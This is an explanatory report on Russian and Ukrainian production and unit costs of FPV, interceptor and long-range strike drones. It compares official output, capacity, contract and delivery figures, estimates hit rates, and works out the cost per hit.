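# Production and unit costs of FPV and strike drones in the Ukraine war

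## What the drones are and what a production figure counts

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both countries have gone from improvising small drones to building millions a year. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap attack craft that a pilot flies into a target using the video feed from the drone's camera. Almost all published production figures come from the Russian and Ukrainian governments. Some cover only FPV drones, while others include all unmanned aircraft, even those that can fly 2,000 kilometres, and some give factory capacity rather than actual output.

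### The types of drone

An FPV drone is usually a small four-rotor craft with a camera at the front and an explosive charge strapped to the frame. The camera sends live video by radio to the goggles of a pilot, who is often several kilometres away, and the pilot's hand controller sends steering commands back over a second radio link. The pilot steers the drone into a vehicle, a dugout or a single soldier. The explosion destroys the drone, so an army that uses FPV drones needs a constant supply of new ones.

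Ukrainian forces had used drones for reconnaissance since 2014 and were dropping explosives from them by 2015, according to *Game of drones*, a commentary from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, dates the arrival of FPV drones on the battlefield to 2023 and attributes it to a shortage of artillery shells. Drones could do part of the work of shells, and small workshops could assemble them from commercial parts, many of them Chinese, without the heavy machinery needed to make shells. Volunteers raised much of the early money. OSW regards drones as a complement to artillery and anti-tank missiles and doubts that they will ever fully replace them.

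The drones' weak point is their radio link, which can be jammed. Russia has deployed thousands of jamming systems along the front, and both armies have looked for ways round jamming. One is terminal guidance, software that steers the drone at the end of its flight. Another is the fibre-optic FPV drone, which unspools a thin glass fibre that carries video and commands. Radio jamming cannot cut that link, hills do not block it, and the pilot can stay underground. But the drone costs more than a radio-controlled one, needs a bigger battery, is less nimble and carries a smaller charge. Ukrainian forces had early models in 2023 but abandoned the idea. Russia fielded its own in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers in the Kursk region from early 2025. Ukraine then took the idea up again.

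Official counts of FPV drones include fibre-optic ones, whose share varies with the group counted. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* cites 30–50% for some Russian units and about 15% for Ukraine. But UNN's *Ukrainian military received the first 100,000 FPV drones* reports that almost a third of the first 100,000 FPV drones Ukrainian units ordered through DOT-Chain Defence, the defence ministry's online marketplace, were fibre-optic. Units choose their own models there, so the higher share may reflect demand at the front more than factory output.

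Long-range strike drones are one-way attack aircraft that fly hundreds of kilometres or more to a target. Russia's main family is the Geran, whose propeller-driven Geran-2 derives from Iran's Shahed-136. Russia launches these together with cheap decoys, such as the Gerbera, meant mainly to draw air-defence fire. A count of Russian long-range drones is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes decoys. Interceptor drones are fast, cheap craft that destroy other drones in the air.

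Some of these types make up a very small share of a count by units. The council's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026) puts the 2025 output of interceptors at 100,000, which is at most 2.5% of the 4 million or more drones that Ukraine built that year. The council gave no number of aircraft for long-range strike, only a production capacity worth $25 billion, out of $55 billion for the whole defence industry. These weapons therefore account for about 45% of the industry's capacity by value, though they would probably be a very small share of the unit count.

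### Five kinds of figure

Some production figures are targets, and these are sometimes later reported as output. In early 2026 the deputy defence minister Sergiy Boyev told a conference of partner countries that Ukraine planned to produce more than 7 million drones that year. dev.ua's *Ukrainian gunsmiths produced 4.5 million drones last year* (2026) relies on a remark by Ihor Fedirko, who heads an association of arms makers, that the ministry had "set a course for contracting" 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. The article's title presents this plan to order FPV drones as the number of drones of all types produced.

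Capacity means what factories could build in a year if they had all the money and parts they needed. It can far exceed what they have ever built, and officials' estimates of it differ. On 24 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky told an industry forum in The Hague that Ukraine could make about 8 million unmanned systems a year but lacked the money, as Rozouvan reported in *Ukraine can manufacture eight million unmanned systems annually, says Zelensky*. Two days later the defence minister, Rustem Umerov, put capacity at 4 million drones a year, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian manufacturers able to produce 4 million drones per year, Umerov says*. "Unmanned systems" includes ground robots, but the army received only about 15,000 of those in 2025, far too few to explain the gap. Umerov also promised the front 4 million drones that year, so his figure may have reflected what the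 state could pay for.

News reports can easily omit the condition attached to a capacity figure. In October 2025 Umerov's successor, Denys Shmyhal, said that Ukraine would be able to produce 20 million drones in 2026 "if partners help with financing", and the news site Novyny.LIVE reported this as *Ukraine plans to build 20 million drones in 2026*. Officials don't always separate capacity from production either. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that the president gave that figure in July as current production. He was most likely describing capacity, because a deputy defence minister gave the same number as capacity in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Industry Capable of Producing 10 Million Drones per Year*, and the forecast for 2026 was still about 7 million in November.

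Contracts record what a buyer has ordered, often months before delivery, and suppliers may fall behind. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported in *Ministry of Defence has supplied 1 million FPV drones* (2025) that its Defence Procurement Agency had contracted over 2 million FPV drones for 2025 and had supplied more than 1 million, about half that number, between January and July. Censor.NET's *DPA delivered just 23% of drones from all contracts* (2025) reports that the anti-corruption campaigner Vitalii Shabunin, working with members of parliament, found that by early summer the agency had delivered only 23% of the drones contracted for the year. Both figures may be right, because the ministry counted only FPV drones, over a somewhat longer period, and its million may include drones ordered the year before. Central contracts also leave out drones ordered by other buyers. In 2024, by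 OSW's figures, the government contracted 1.6 million drones while factories built about 2.2 million.

Output, the number of drones factories built in a given period, is closest to the everyday meaning of "production". Ukraine tends to publish it as a round total for all types of drones, counting a reconnaissance aircraft and an FPV drone as one each. The total includes drones that have not reached soldiers, and it counts drones regardless of where their motors and cameras came from.

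Delivery figures count the drones the armed forces received. They can include imports and drones built the year before, so they do not measure domestic output. A delivered drone also may not be fit to fly. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, described one supplier who won a town council's tender for 1,000 FPV drones and fitted them with poor cameras and video transmitters. When town councils buy drones for the army, as in that case, no single agency has a record of the full number.

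### Ukraine in 2025

Published figures for Ukraine in 2025 differ by millions but do not contradict one another. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine produced at least 4 million drones. Wall (2026) reported in *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* that the defence ministry said "more than 4 million" on 21 April 2026. The main source for deliveries is *Denys Shmyhal*, a statement from late 2025 that the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine named after the minister.

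| Kind of figure | Number | What it counts | Question it answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, as of 2026 | More than 8 million a year | FPV drones | How many could Ukrainian factories build with enough money and parts? | National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine |
| Output, 2025 | At least 4 million | Drones of all types | How many did they build? | Euromaidan Press |
| Deliveries, 2025 | About 3 million, expected by year-end | FPV drones | How many did the armed forces receive? | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
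| Deliveries through the Defence Procurement Agency | 2.4 million | FPV drones | How many came through the ministry's main buyer? | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
| Deliveries through DOT-Chain Defence | 200,000 | "UAVs" | How many did units order for themselves online? | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |

Dividing one row by another gives unreliable ratios. Three million over eight million would put factory output at under 40% of capacity, but the capacity figure describes the start of 2026 and the deliveries cover the year before, when the industry was still growing. Three million over four million would make three-quarters of Ukrainian drones FPV drones, but the 4 million is a minimum and the ministry said only that most of the army's drones were Ukrainian-made.

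OSW expected output of more than 4.5 million drones in 2025, including over 2 million FPV drones. Total output was close to that forecast, but FPV deliveries exceeded the forecast for FPV drones by about a million. Manufacturers may have shifted towards FPV drones during the year, or OSW may have treated the agency's contracts, also "over 2 million", as all FPV production.

The agency and the marketplace together account for 2.6 million of the 3 million. Some of the remaining 400,000 had probably not yet been delivered, since 3 million was the total the ministry expected by the end of the year. Others may have come through the channels that Umerov listed in NikVesti's *Umierov* (2025), which include the State Special Communications Service and direct supply to the brigades. In 2025 the ministry counted DOT-Chain's drones in addition to the agency's 2.4 million, whereas Mukhina's *Fifteen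 months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist* (2026) describes them as one in five of the drones the agency buys. The agency's totals for the two years are therefore comparable only if both include the marketplace's drones or both exclude them.

Confusing FPV drones with all drones distorts growth rates as well as totals. The ministry said that FPV deliveries in 2025 would be nearly 2.5 times those of 2024. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) presented this as a 2.5-fold surge in Kyiv's "drone output". Based on the published totals of 2.2 million and at least 4 million, output of all drone types rose about 1.8-fold.

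### The 370% headline

A larger error of the same sort appeared in October 2026 in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026), which reported on a ministry press release. The release, quoted by the state news agency Ukrinform in *Із початку року Міноборони законтрактувало на 300% більше БПЛА* (2026), was about purchasing. According to the release, the procurement agency's contracts for FPV drones in 2026 already exceeded those for all of 2025 by 54%, and deliveries had grown to almost 3.7 times their earlier volume.

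The headline changes deliveries to production and FPV drones to drones in general. It also gives the increase as 370%, but growth to 3.7 times the old level is a rise of 270%.

The release did not give the period that the 3.7 is measured against, but it must be shorter than a year, presumably the same months of 2025. Powers took the ministry to be comparing 2026 so far with the whole of 2025. The agency supplied at least 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, so that reading would require nearly 9 million deliveries so far in 2026. Ukraine expected to build only about 7 million drones of every type in all of 2026, according to Meduza's *Why Ukraine's defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

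The ministry's headline gives a 300% increase in drones contracted compared with 2025, but its text gives an increase of only 54% for FPV contracts. Either orders for other types grew many times over, or the 300% refers to something other than units, such as money.

### Who publishes the figures, and who checks them

Ukrainian ministers and their deputies supply most of the numbers on Ukraine, often while asking for money. Boyev gave his target of 7 million in a speech in which he also said Ukraine needed $60 billion in security assistance from partners, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Sergiy Boyev at OFDEF conference*. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils ambitious plan to produce 20 million drones annually* (2026) reports that another deputy minister told NATO parliamentarians in June 2026 that Ukraine could eventually build 20 million drones a year, and called for more funding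 in the same address. Officials can use high capacity figures to persuade donors that factories are idle for lack of money, and high delivery figures to answer critics at home who complain of delays. These incentives don't make the numbers false, but they give officials a reason to choose the largest one available.

Much of what outsiders know about Russian production comes from HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, often through Ukrainian commanders. The widely repeated plan for 7.3 million Russian FPV drones in 2026 became public this way, in a post by the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, that UNN covered in *RF plans to produce over 7.3 million strike drones in 2026*. HUR has sources that journalists lack, but Kyiv also benefits when its partners see a growing threat. The 7.3 million figure is also a target that Ukraine attributes to Russia, not a count of drones produced.

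Russian officials have the opposite interest, which is to look productive without revealing quantities. The state statistics service publishes growth rates without a base in units, so nobody can convert them into a number of drones. By its figures, production of drones and related systems rose 117% in April 2026 from a year earlier, according to Ukrainian News' *Russia sharply increases drone production* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Outside analysts have less at stake, but they mostly start from the same official totals.

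These figures are hard to check because Ukraine classifies most of its drone purchases. By OSW's figures, open tenders covered 15.4 billion of the 114 billion hryvnias that the government committed to drones in 2024, or about 14%. Ukraine's state auditor, the Accounting Chamber, can examine more of this spending. It announced an audit of unmanned systems procurement in August 2025, in *Delays in the supply of drones* (2025). In March 2026 it found that more than half of the state contracts for Ukrainian-made unmanned systems broke procurement law, as Komersant Ukrainian reported in *Problems with drone procurement*. Classified government audits that the New York Times obtained put losses to fraud, waste and mismanagement across all defence procurement at about $1.2 billion for 2024, according to Hromadske's *Secret audits show Ukraine lost $1.2 billion to fraud, waste*. These findings are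 good reason to distrust contract totals as a guide to deliveries, but they don't provide an independent count of drones.

Customs records can be used to check some official claims about drone imports. They show that nearly 600,000 light drones entered Ukraine from China in 2024. In late May 2025 Zelensky said that China had stopped supplying drones to Ukraine and the European Union. OSW compared his statement with Ukrainian customs data and figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and found that neither supported it.

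## How many drones Ukraine and Russia build

Ukraine built at least 4 million drones in 2025, but Russia's output is far less certain. Ukrainian intelligence said in 2025 that Russia planned to build 2 million FPV drones that year, and in 2026 Ukraine's General Staff implied that Russia had built about twice that many. Both countries build far fewer long-range drones, roughly 10,000 a month each by autumn 2026, and the Russian figure includes decoys.

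| Country and type | Period | Number | Kind of figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, all types | 2023 | 0.8 million | Output | Euromaidan Press |
| Ukraine, all types | 2024 | 2.2 million | Output | Euromaidan Press |
| Ukraine, all types | 2025 | At least 4 million | Output | Euromaidan Press |
| Ukraine, all types | 2026 | More than 7 million | Target | Deputy defence minister Boyev, early 2026 |
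| Ukraine, all types | 2026 | 10 million a year | Probably capacity | Zelensky, July 2026 |
| Ukraine, FPV | 2026 | 6–7 million | Output (forecast) | Pentagon, July 2026 |
| Ukraine, FPV | 2026 | 8–9 million | Output (forecast) | Yehor Firsov, soldier and former MP, November 2026 |
| Ukraine, long-range | August 2026 | 200–300 a day | Output | Zelensky |
| Ukraine, interceptors | 2025 | 100,000 | Output | National Security and Defense Council |
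| Russia, all types | 2023 | About 140,000 | Deliveries | Putin, September 2024 |
| Russia, all types | 2024 | Nearly 1.4 million | Target | Putin, September 2024 |
| Russia, all types | 2024 | Over 1.5 million | Deliveries | Putin, April 2025 |
| Russia, FPV | 2025 | 2 million | Target | Ukrainian intelligence, 2025 |
| Russia, FPV | 2025 | About 4 million | Output (implied) | Ukraine's General Staff, April 2026 |
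| Russia, FPV | 2026 | 7.3 million | Target | Syrskyi, May 2026 |
| Russia, long-range | 2025 | 30,000, plus 30,000 decoys | Target | Ukrainian intelligence, 2025 |
| Russia, long-range and decoys | 2026 | Over 100,000 a year | Contracts | HUR, October 2026 |
| Russia, long-range and decoys | Autumn 2026 | About 10,000 a month | Output | HUR, October 2026 |
| Russia, jet-powered Gerans | Autumn 2026 | 2,000–4,000 a month | Output | HUR and other Ukrainian sources |
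| Russia, Geran-2 | Autumn 2026 | About 2,000 a month | Output | HUR, October 2026 |

### Ukraine's growth since 2023

In December 2023 Zelensky pledged that Ukraine would build a million drones in the coming year. In July 2026 he recalled that the pledge had met with scepticism (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year*). Factories built 2.2 million drones in 2024, more than double the pledge. The scepticism is a little odd, because a million would have been only a quarter more than the 800,000 now given for 2023. Either the doubters did not know how much small workshops were already building, or the 800,000 is a later and more generous count.

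Output grew 2.75-fold in 2024 and at least 1.8-fold in 2025, and the plan for 2026 requires growth of about 1.75-fold. Euromaidan Press describes this as roughly doubling every year, which is fair as an average, although percentage growth is slowing. The annual increase in output has kept rising, from 1.4 million drones in 2024 to 1.8 million in 2025 and a planned 3 million in 2026.

Demand still well exceeds supply. The same article cites an OSW estimate from October 2025 that a brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month but needs around 2,500. Ukrainian manufacturers also depend on foreign parts. They make only about a quarter of the flight controllers in Ukrainian FPV drones and 14% of the motors and thermal cameras. China remains a critical supplier.

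### Competing claims for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 differ partly because they count different things. TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* cites independent analysts who expected 5 to 6 million drones, including naval ones. *Pentagon Admits US Drone Production Remains Far Behind Ukraine* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that in July the Pentagon expected Ukraine to make 6 to 7 million FPV drones alone. The Pentagon planned to order fewer than 200,000 drones by the following February. Its forecast for Ukraine is so close to Boyev's plan for drones of all types that someone may have mistaken the plan's total for a count of FPV drones, an error that also distorts several of the figures for 2025.

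Firsov gave the highest forecast, telling an interviewer in late November that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026. He said this counted only airborne FPV drones, not bombers, fixed-wing drones or interceptors. The headline of РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) presents the drones as already built, but the article gives the figure as his estimate for the whole year. If he is right, Ukraine's total for all types would be close to the 10 million that Zelensky gave in July. Factories would then be running near full capacity, which is hard to reconcile with officials' complaint that much of the industry stands idle for lack of money.

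The number of missions provides a rough check on Firsov's forecast. Syrskyi reported that Ukraine's unmanned systems carried out nearly 357,000 combat missions in April 2026 (Romanenko, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*). The forecast works out to about 700,000 FPV drones a month, roughly twice the number of April missions, which included flights by reusable drones. Some FPV drones break or are used for training, and both production and missions probably increased after April, but a gap that large would still leave several million drones unaccounted for over a year.

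Purchasing figures support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The Defence Procurement Agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025. If its contracts for that year covered about the same number, the 54% increase reported in October puts its 2026 contracts at about 3.7 million. To reach 8 million, Ukraine would need either very large late orders or purchases of more than 4 million drones by other buyers, who accounted for at most 600,000 in 2025.

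The 3.7-fold growth in deliveries that the ministry reported is weak evidence for Firsov's forecast, because it may not refer to FPV drones. Powers also reports from the same press release that the agency had contracted 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The agency had contracted over 2 million FPV drones by July 2025, so if this multiple referred to FPV drones, the new total would be more than 11 million, which is incompatible with a 54% rise. The larger multiples must include other types of drone, or refer to money rather than the number of drones. On this evidence, the planned 7 million drones of all types is more plausible than 8 or 9 million FPV drones.

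### How many FPV drones Russia builds

In September 2024, President Vladimir Putin said that the Russian armed forces had received about 140,000 drones of various types in 2023 and that production would rise almost tenfold in 2024 (Romanenko, *Putin announces plans to increase Russian drone production in 2024*, 2024). *Putin says Russia is ramping up drone production tenfold* (Report, 2024), which draws on Reuters, gives the target as nearly 1.4 million. In April 2025, Putin said that deliveries in 2024 had passed 1.5 million and that about 4,000 FPV drones a day were going to the front. The transcript of his opening remarks, *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (Kremlin, 2025), gives no unit target for 2025. He said only that these weapons were still in short supply and that there were plans to make more.

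At 4,000 a day, FPV drones would make up almost all of the 1.5 million, leaving very few reconnaissance aircraft. Russia probably reached that rate only partway through the year and so delivered fewer FPV drones in total. According to the defence publisher Janes, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov gave nearly the same daily number in July 2024, but for production. DroneXL (2025) mistakenly omits the word "daily" and reports that Russia's 1.5 million drones included approximately 4,000 FPV drones.

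The figures for later years come from Ukraine, and they conflict. In 2025 Ukrainian intelligence said that Russia aimed to build 2 million FPV drones that year, according to The Kyiv Independent. In April 2026 the General Staff said that Russia planned more than 7 million FPV drones for 2026, "3 million more than last year", according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026). That implies about 4 million for 2025, twice the earlier plan. Syrskyi's figure of 7.3 million, published in May, works out to 20,000 a day, five times the rate that Putin gave for 2024. TechRadar attributes a much lower estimate to Ukrainian intelligence, 1.2 to 1.8 million Russian drones a year, but that range is centered near Putin's total for 2024 and is probably out of date.

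Russia's official statistics can help narrow the range for 2025. According to Ukrainian News, they show production of drones and related systems growing by an average of 68% over the year. Applied to the 1.5 million drones delivered in 2024, that gives about 2.5 million in 2025. To reach 4 million, production would have had to grow by about 167%. A Russian forecasting centre, cited by DroneXL from Reuters, put output in May 2025 at 1.6 times the 2024 monthly average, or about 200,000 drones a month on the same base. This is consistent with the 68%, but the centre may well have used the same official data. The statistics may also include civilian drones, so they don't necessarily measure what the army receives. They may track value instead of units, in which case a shift towards cheap FPV drones would mean that the number of drones grew faster than the index.

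If the 117% growth that the statistics service reported for April 2026 held for the whole year, 2.5 million would become about 5.4 million. On 17 July, deputy defence minister Alexei Krivoruchko said that the number of drones delivered to the troops had "more than doubled compared to 2025", according to *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That would mean more than 5 million drones if the 2025 figure was 2.5 million, or more than 8 million if it was 4 million. His claim supports rapid growth but does not establish the 2025 figure.

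Ukrainian figures suggest that Russia flew far fewer drones in April than its 7.3 million plan implies. The General Staff statement that put the plan at more than 7 million also said that Ukraine had a 1.3 to 1 advantage in the use of strike drones. Ukraine flew 357,000 unmanned missions of all kinds that month, so at that ratio Russia used no more than about 275,000 strike drones. Its plan would require roughly 600,000 a month. Russia could have been building stocks or only starting to expand, but the General Staff also had a reason to overstate Ukraine's advantage.

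In November the European defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, cited a still larger Ukrainian estimate that Russia would use about 10 million drones in 2026 and perhaps 20 million in 2027. Δημητράτος (2026), in *Η Ρωσία θα αναπτύξει 20 εκατ. drones ενάντια στην Ουκρανία το 2027*, reports that he presented it while the EU was preparing €14.4 billion for drones and ammunition for Ukraine. Even if Russia met its FPV plan and used every one of those drones, it would need another 2.7 million of other types to reach 10 million.

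This evidence favours Russian output of 2 to 3 million FPV drones in 2025 over the implied 4 million, but does not rule out the higher number. For 2026, Russian data give some support to an output of around 5 million, while 7.3 million is still a plan.

### Russia's long-range drones and the move to jets

Russia builds most of its Gerans in the Alabuga Special Economic Zone in Tatarstan, a region east of Moscow. Ukrainian intelligence described a 2025 plan for 30,000 strike drones and 30,000 decoys, or 5,000 aircraft a month. Zelensky said earlier that year that Moscow was working towards as many as 500 long-range drones a day, according to The Kyiv Independent.

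By October 2026, HUR put output at about 10,000 a month, or some 330 a day, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026). This was twice the planned rate for 2025 but well short of 500 a day. The total included unarmed decoys and electronic reconnaissance drones. HUR identified about 4,000 as jet-powered and about 2,000 as standard Geran-2s. The other 4,000 must be mainly decoys and reconnaissance drones, so Russia probably builds nearer 6,000 Gerans a month for strikes.

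Orders are in line with this. HUR said that state orders for Gerans and decoys had passed 100,000 a year, and output at the October rate would be 120,000 a year. The headline of *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) calls the order simply Russia's "drone order". Readers who took that to include FPV drones would underestimate Russia's plans by a factor of about 70.

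Leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, imply lower output. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan could add 28,000 drone bodies a year and raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78% by 2029. If 28,000 is 78% of current output, Russia was building about 36,000 a year, or 3,000 a month, when the planners made the calculation. That is half the combined total of HUR's figures for jets and Geran-2s. The planners may have used 2025 numbers, since 36,000 is close to the plan for that year, and the increase since then came largely from jets.

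Russia's move to jet drones took about two and a half years, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*, which relies on the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express. Iran showed its jet-powered Shahed-238 in December 2023, and a month later Ukrainian forces shot down one of the first jet drones Russia used. HUR reported in February 2025 that Russia was setting up production of its own version, the Geran-3. Russia dropped the Geran-3 because it cruised at only about 280 to 330 kilometres an hour, slow enough for Ukraine's interceptor drones to catch. Russia tested the Geran-4 between October and December 2025, and the Geran-5 appeared in public alongside it in January 2026. Both fly at 400 to 500 kilometres an hour, according to NV, which leaves machine-gun crews on the ground very little time to fire. Russian planners began shifting factories towards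 producing these two models in the summer of 2026.

Ukrainian sources disagree about how many jet-powered drones Russia makes. Defense Express estimated about 3,000 a month at the start of September. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* reports that sources in Ukraine's defence forces told RBC-Ukraine on 1 October that the figure was about 2,000. HUR put it at about 4,000 on 20 October. An output near 3,000 fits the number of launches best. Zelensky said on 26 September that Russia had launched more than 2,730 jet-powered drones that month, according to *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026). That is about 105 a day, or 3,150 over a full month. If Russia was making only 2,000 a month, it would have had to draw heavily on stocks of a weapon it had only recently begun to mass-produce. An output of 4,000 is possible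 if production rose in October or Russia was stockpiling the drones for winter.

Estimates of Russia's stockpile also differ. RBC-Ukraine's sources thought Russia had about 10,000 propeller-driven strike drones in late September, whereas HUR counted about 6,200 Gerans of all versions three weeks later. For the stockpile to shrink that much, Russia would have had to fire thousands more drones than it built in those weeks, so it is more likely that the two counts cover different things, and one may include decoys.

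Engines may limit further growth. Most of the small turbojets come from China, and Defense Express reports that they enter Russia as civilian products. Russia is also trying to make its own. Zelensky said that Moscow planned to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027, citing internal Russian documents that Ukrainian intelligence had obtained. Such a budget would suggest that Russian planners expect to get the engines.

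### Ukraine's long-range drones and interceptors

On 24 August 2026 Zelensky said that Ukraine produced about 200 to 300 drones a day and needed more than three times as many (Fenbert, 2026, *'We need more money'*). He must have meant long-range drones, because 7 million drones of all types a year is more than 19,000 a day. Four days later he said that Ukraine was launching more than 300 long-range drones a day on average and should launch 1,000 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Zelensky calls for Ukraine to launch 1,000 drones at Russia daily*). *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (Militarnyi, 2026) refers to launches in its title, but its summary gives the same two numbers as production. The difference matters little for the current rate, since Ukraine seems to launch these drones about as fast as it gets them. It matters more for the 1,000 a day, because that is a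 goal for launches, and imported drones could help to meet it.

A rate of 300 a day is about 110,000 a year, above Ukraine's 2025 target, which was in the tens of thousands. It is also about 9,000 a month, close to Russia's 10,000, which includes decoys. At 1,000 a day, Ukraine would need 365,000 a year. In November it planned to triple its deep strikes and double its drone supplies (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes*), although Washington had asked it to prioritize the front line and medium-range targets. Tripling the August rate would mean about 900 a day.

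Some of the increase will come from factories abroad. *German Auterion and Ukrainian Airlogix Begin Production of 5,000+ Drones for Ukraine* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that the two companies' joint plant has begun making more than 5,000 long-range drones for Ukraine. At 300 a day, 5,000 drones would last less than three weeks. Britain promised at least 120,000 drones for 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine.

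Ukraine built 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, or about 270 a day. Most were designed to catch propeller-driven Gerans, and many will be too slow for the new jet-powered ones. Zelensky said in September 2026 that Ukraine was expanding interceptor production and testing several new prototypes in combat. Later that month, one of the new models brought down a Geran-5 flying at 425 kilometres an hour, according to UNITED24 Media.

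## What a drone costs and what a hit costs

A Ukrainian 10-inch FPV drone cost roughly $230 to $800 in April 2026. Most FPV drones miss, so each hit costs several times the price of a drone, or about $1,200 to $2,500 on the available evidence. Whether that is good value depends on what the drone destroys and whether a cheaper weapon could have destroyed it. Ukrainian officials credit FPV drones with 60% of Russian losses, but that share probably includes some losses other weapons caused.

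### Purchase prices

FPV drone prices in April ranged from 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias, according to *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (Koval, 2026), an interview with Valerii Zarubin, co-founder of the drone maker BlueBird Tech. BlueBird's own 10-inch model cost 15,800 hryvnias, or about $360. Much of the variation in price is due to equipment. Night vision alone doubles the price, according to *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025).

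Financing also adds to the price. Manufacturers pay in advance for Chinese parts, buy them through intermediaries in the United States or Europe, and can wait six months for delivery. Zarubin said their loans typically charge 2% to 7% interest a month. Borrowing the full cost of a $500 drone for six months would add $60 to $210 in simple interest.

Larger production runs have not made BlueBird's drones cheaper. Ukrainian companies spread production over dozens of small workshops for security instead of using one large factory, and wages have risen sharply. Zarubin, who has an interest in justifying his prices, said that comparable drones in a US military programme cost about $5,000 each to produce. He attributed the higher US cost to higher margins, slower development and the avoidance of Chinese parts.

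Other types of drone cost far more than FPV drones. Defence Blog collected prices from manufacturers and military experts in the fourth year of the war for *What Ukraine's drones really cost*. Euromaidan Press' *Thousands more drones* gives a lower price for a lighter class of long-range drone.

| Type | Price of one drone | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FPV, 10-inch | $230–800 | Koval |
| FPV, typical | About $400 | Defence Blog |
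| Interceptor, small | $1,500–2,000 | Koval |
| Interceptor, fixed-wing | About $5,000 | Defence Blog |
| Ukrainian long-range, FP-1 class | About $50,000 | Euromaidan Press |
| Ukrainian long-range, other models | $110,000–300,000 | Defence Blog |
| Russian Geran | $30,000–50,000 | Koval (Zarubin's estimate) |

An average price across all these types is a poor guide to the price of any one of them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026) reports contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias, or about $7.6 billion, for the first half of 2026. If the second half matched the first, and the money bought the 7 million drones planned for the year, the average would be nearly $2,200 per drone. That is more than five times the price of a typical FPV drone, even though FPV drones made up the largest share of the drones contracted.

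A small share of expensive long-range drones can account for the difference. Even at $50,000 each, a year's output of 110,000 long-range drones, under 2% of the total, would cost $5.5 billion. That is about twice what the other 6.9 million drones would cost at $400 each.

Ukraine's backers have a growing interest in distinguishing what a drone costs from what a hit costs. European commissioner Kubilius said drones made up 31% of Ukraine's weapons needs in early 2026 and could reach 62% in 2027, according to 24 Канал's *Росія може застосувати проти України 20 мільйонів дронів у 2027 році* (2026).

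### How many drones hit

The best-known estimate of hit rates comes from *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a paper by Watling and Reynolds for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. It reports that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill, and that most of those that did hit armoured vehicles failed to destroy them. Watling and Reynolds visited five Ukrainian brigades and several assault units on the Donetsk and Sumy fronts in November 2024 and January 2025. They describe their work as field notes, not an academic study, so the range is better read as an informed estimate than as a count of flights.

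Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, counted flights while serving for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. He recorded a hit only when the drone reached the right target and its charge exploded, and 43% of sorties met that standard. Russian jamming brought down 31%, and in about 10% the drone struck the target but did not explode. At least another 3% were lost to interference from other drones, and about 3% more to unannounced Ukrainian jamming. These figures come from one team in one of the hardest-fought sectors, and nobody outside the team checked them.

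The success rate drops to 20–30% if the count includes missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming. This lower rate better measures how often a commander who asks for a strike gets one. The 43% rate is better for calculating the cost of a hit, because a declined mission does not use up a drone. Jajcay put the materiel for a sortie at about $500, which makes the cost per hit about $1,160. About a quarter of the drones had faults that prevented take-off. If the team could neither repair them nor reuse their parts, the cost per hit would rise to about $1,550. At the 20–40% hit rate that Watling and Reynolds' estimate implies, $500 sorties would cost $1,250 to $2,500 per hit.

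A mortar shell or a munition dropped from a reusable drone costs less than $100. Jajcay complained mainly that commanders used FPV drones for work that these cheaper weapons could have done. Precision strikes that only an FPV drone could deliver made up a single-digit percentage of missions, which puts the cost of each one above $5,000. Such strikes may still be worth the money, since mortars struggle to hit moving vehicles or soldiers inside bunkers, as Jajcay acknowledged in a later article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. His figure for a shell also covers only one shot, and a mortar crew may need several to hit a target.

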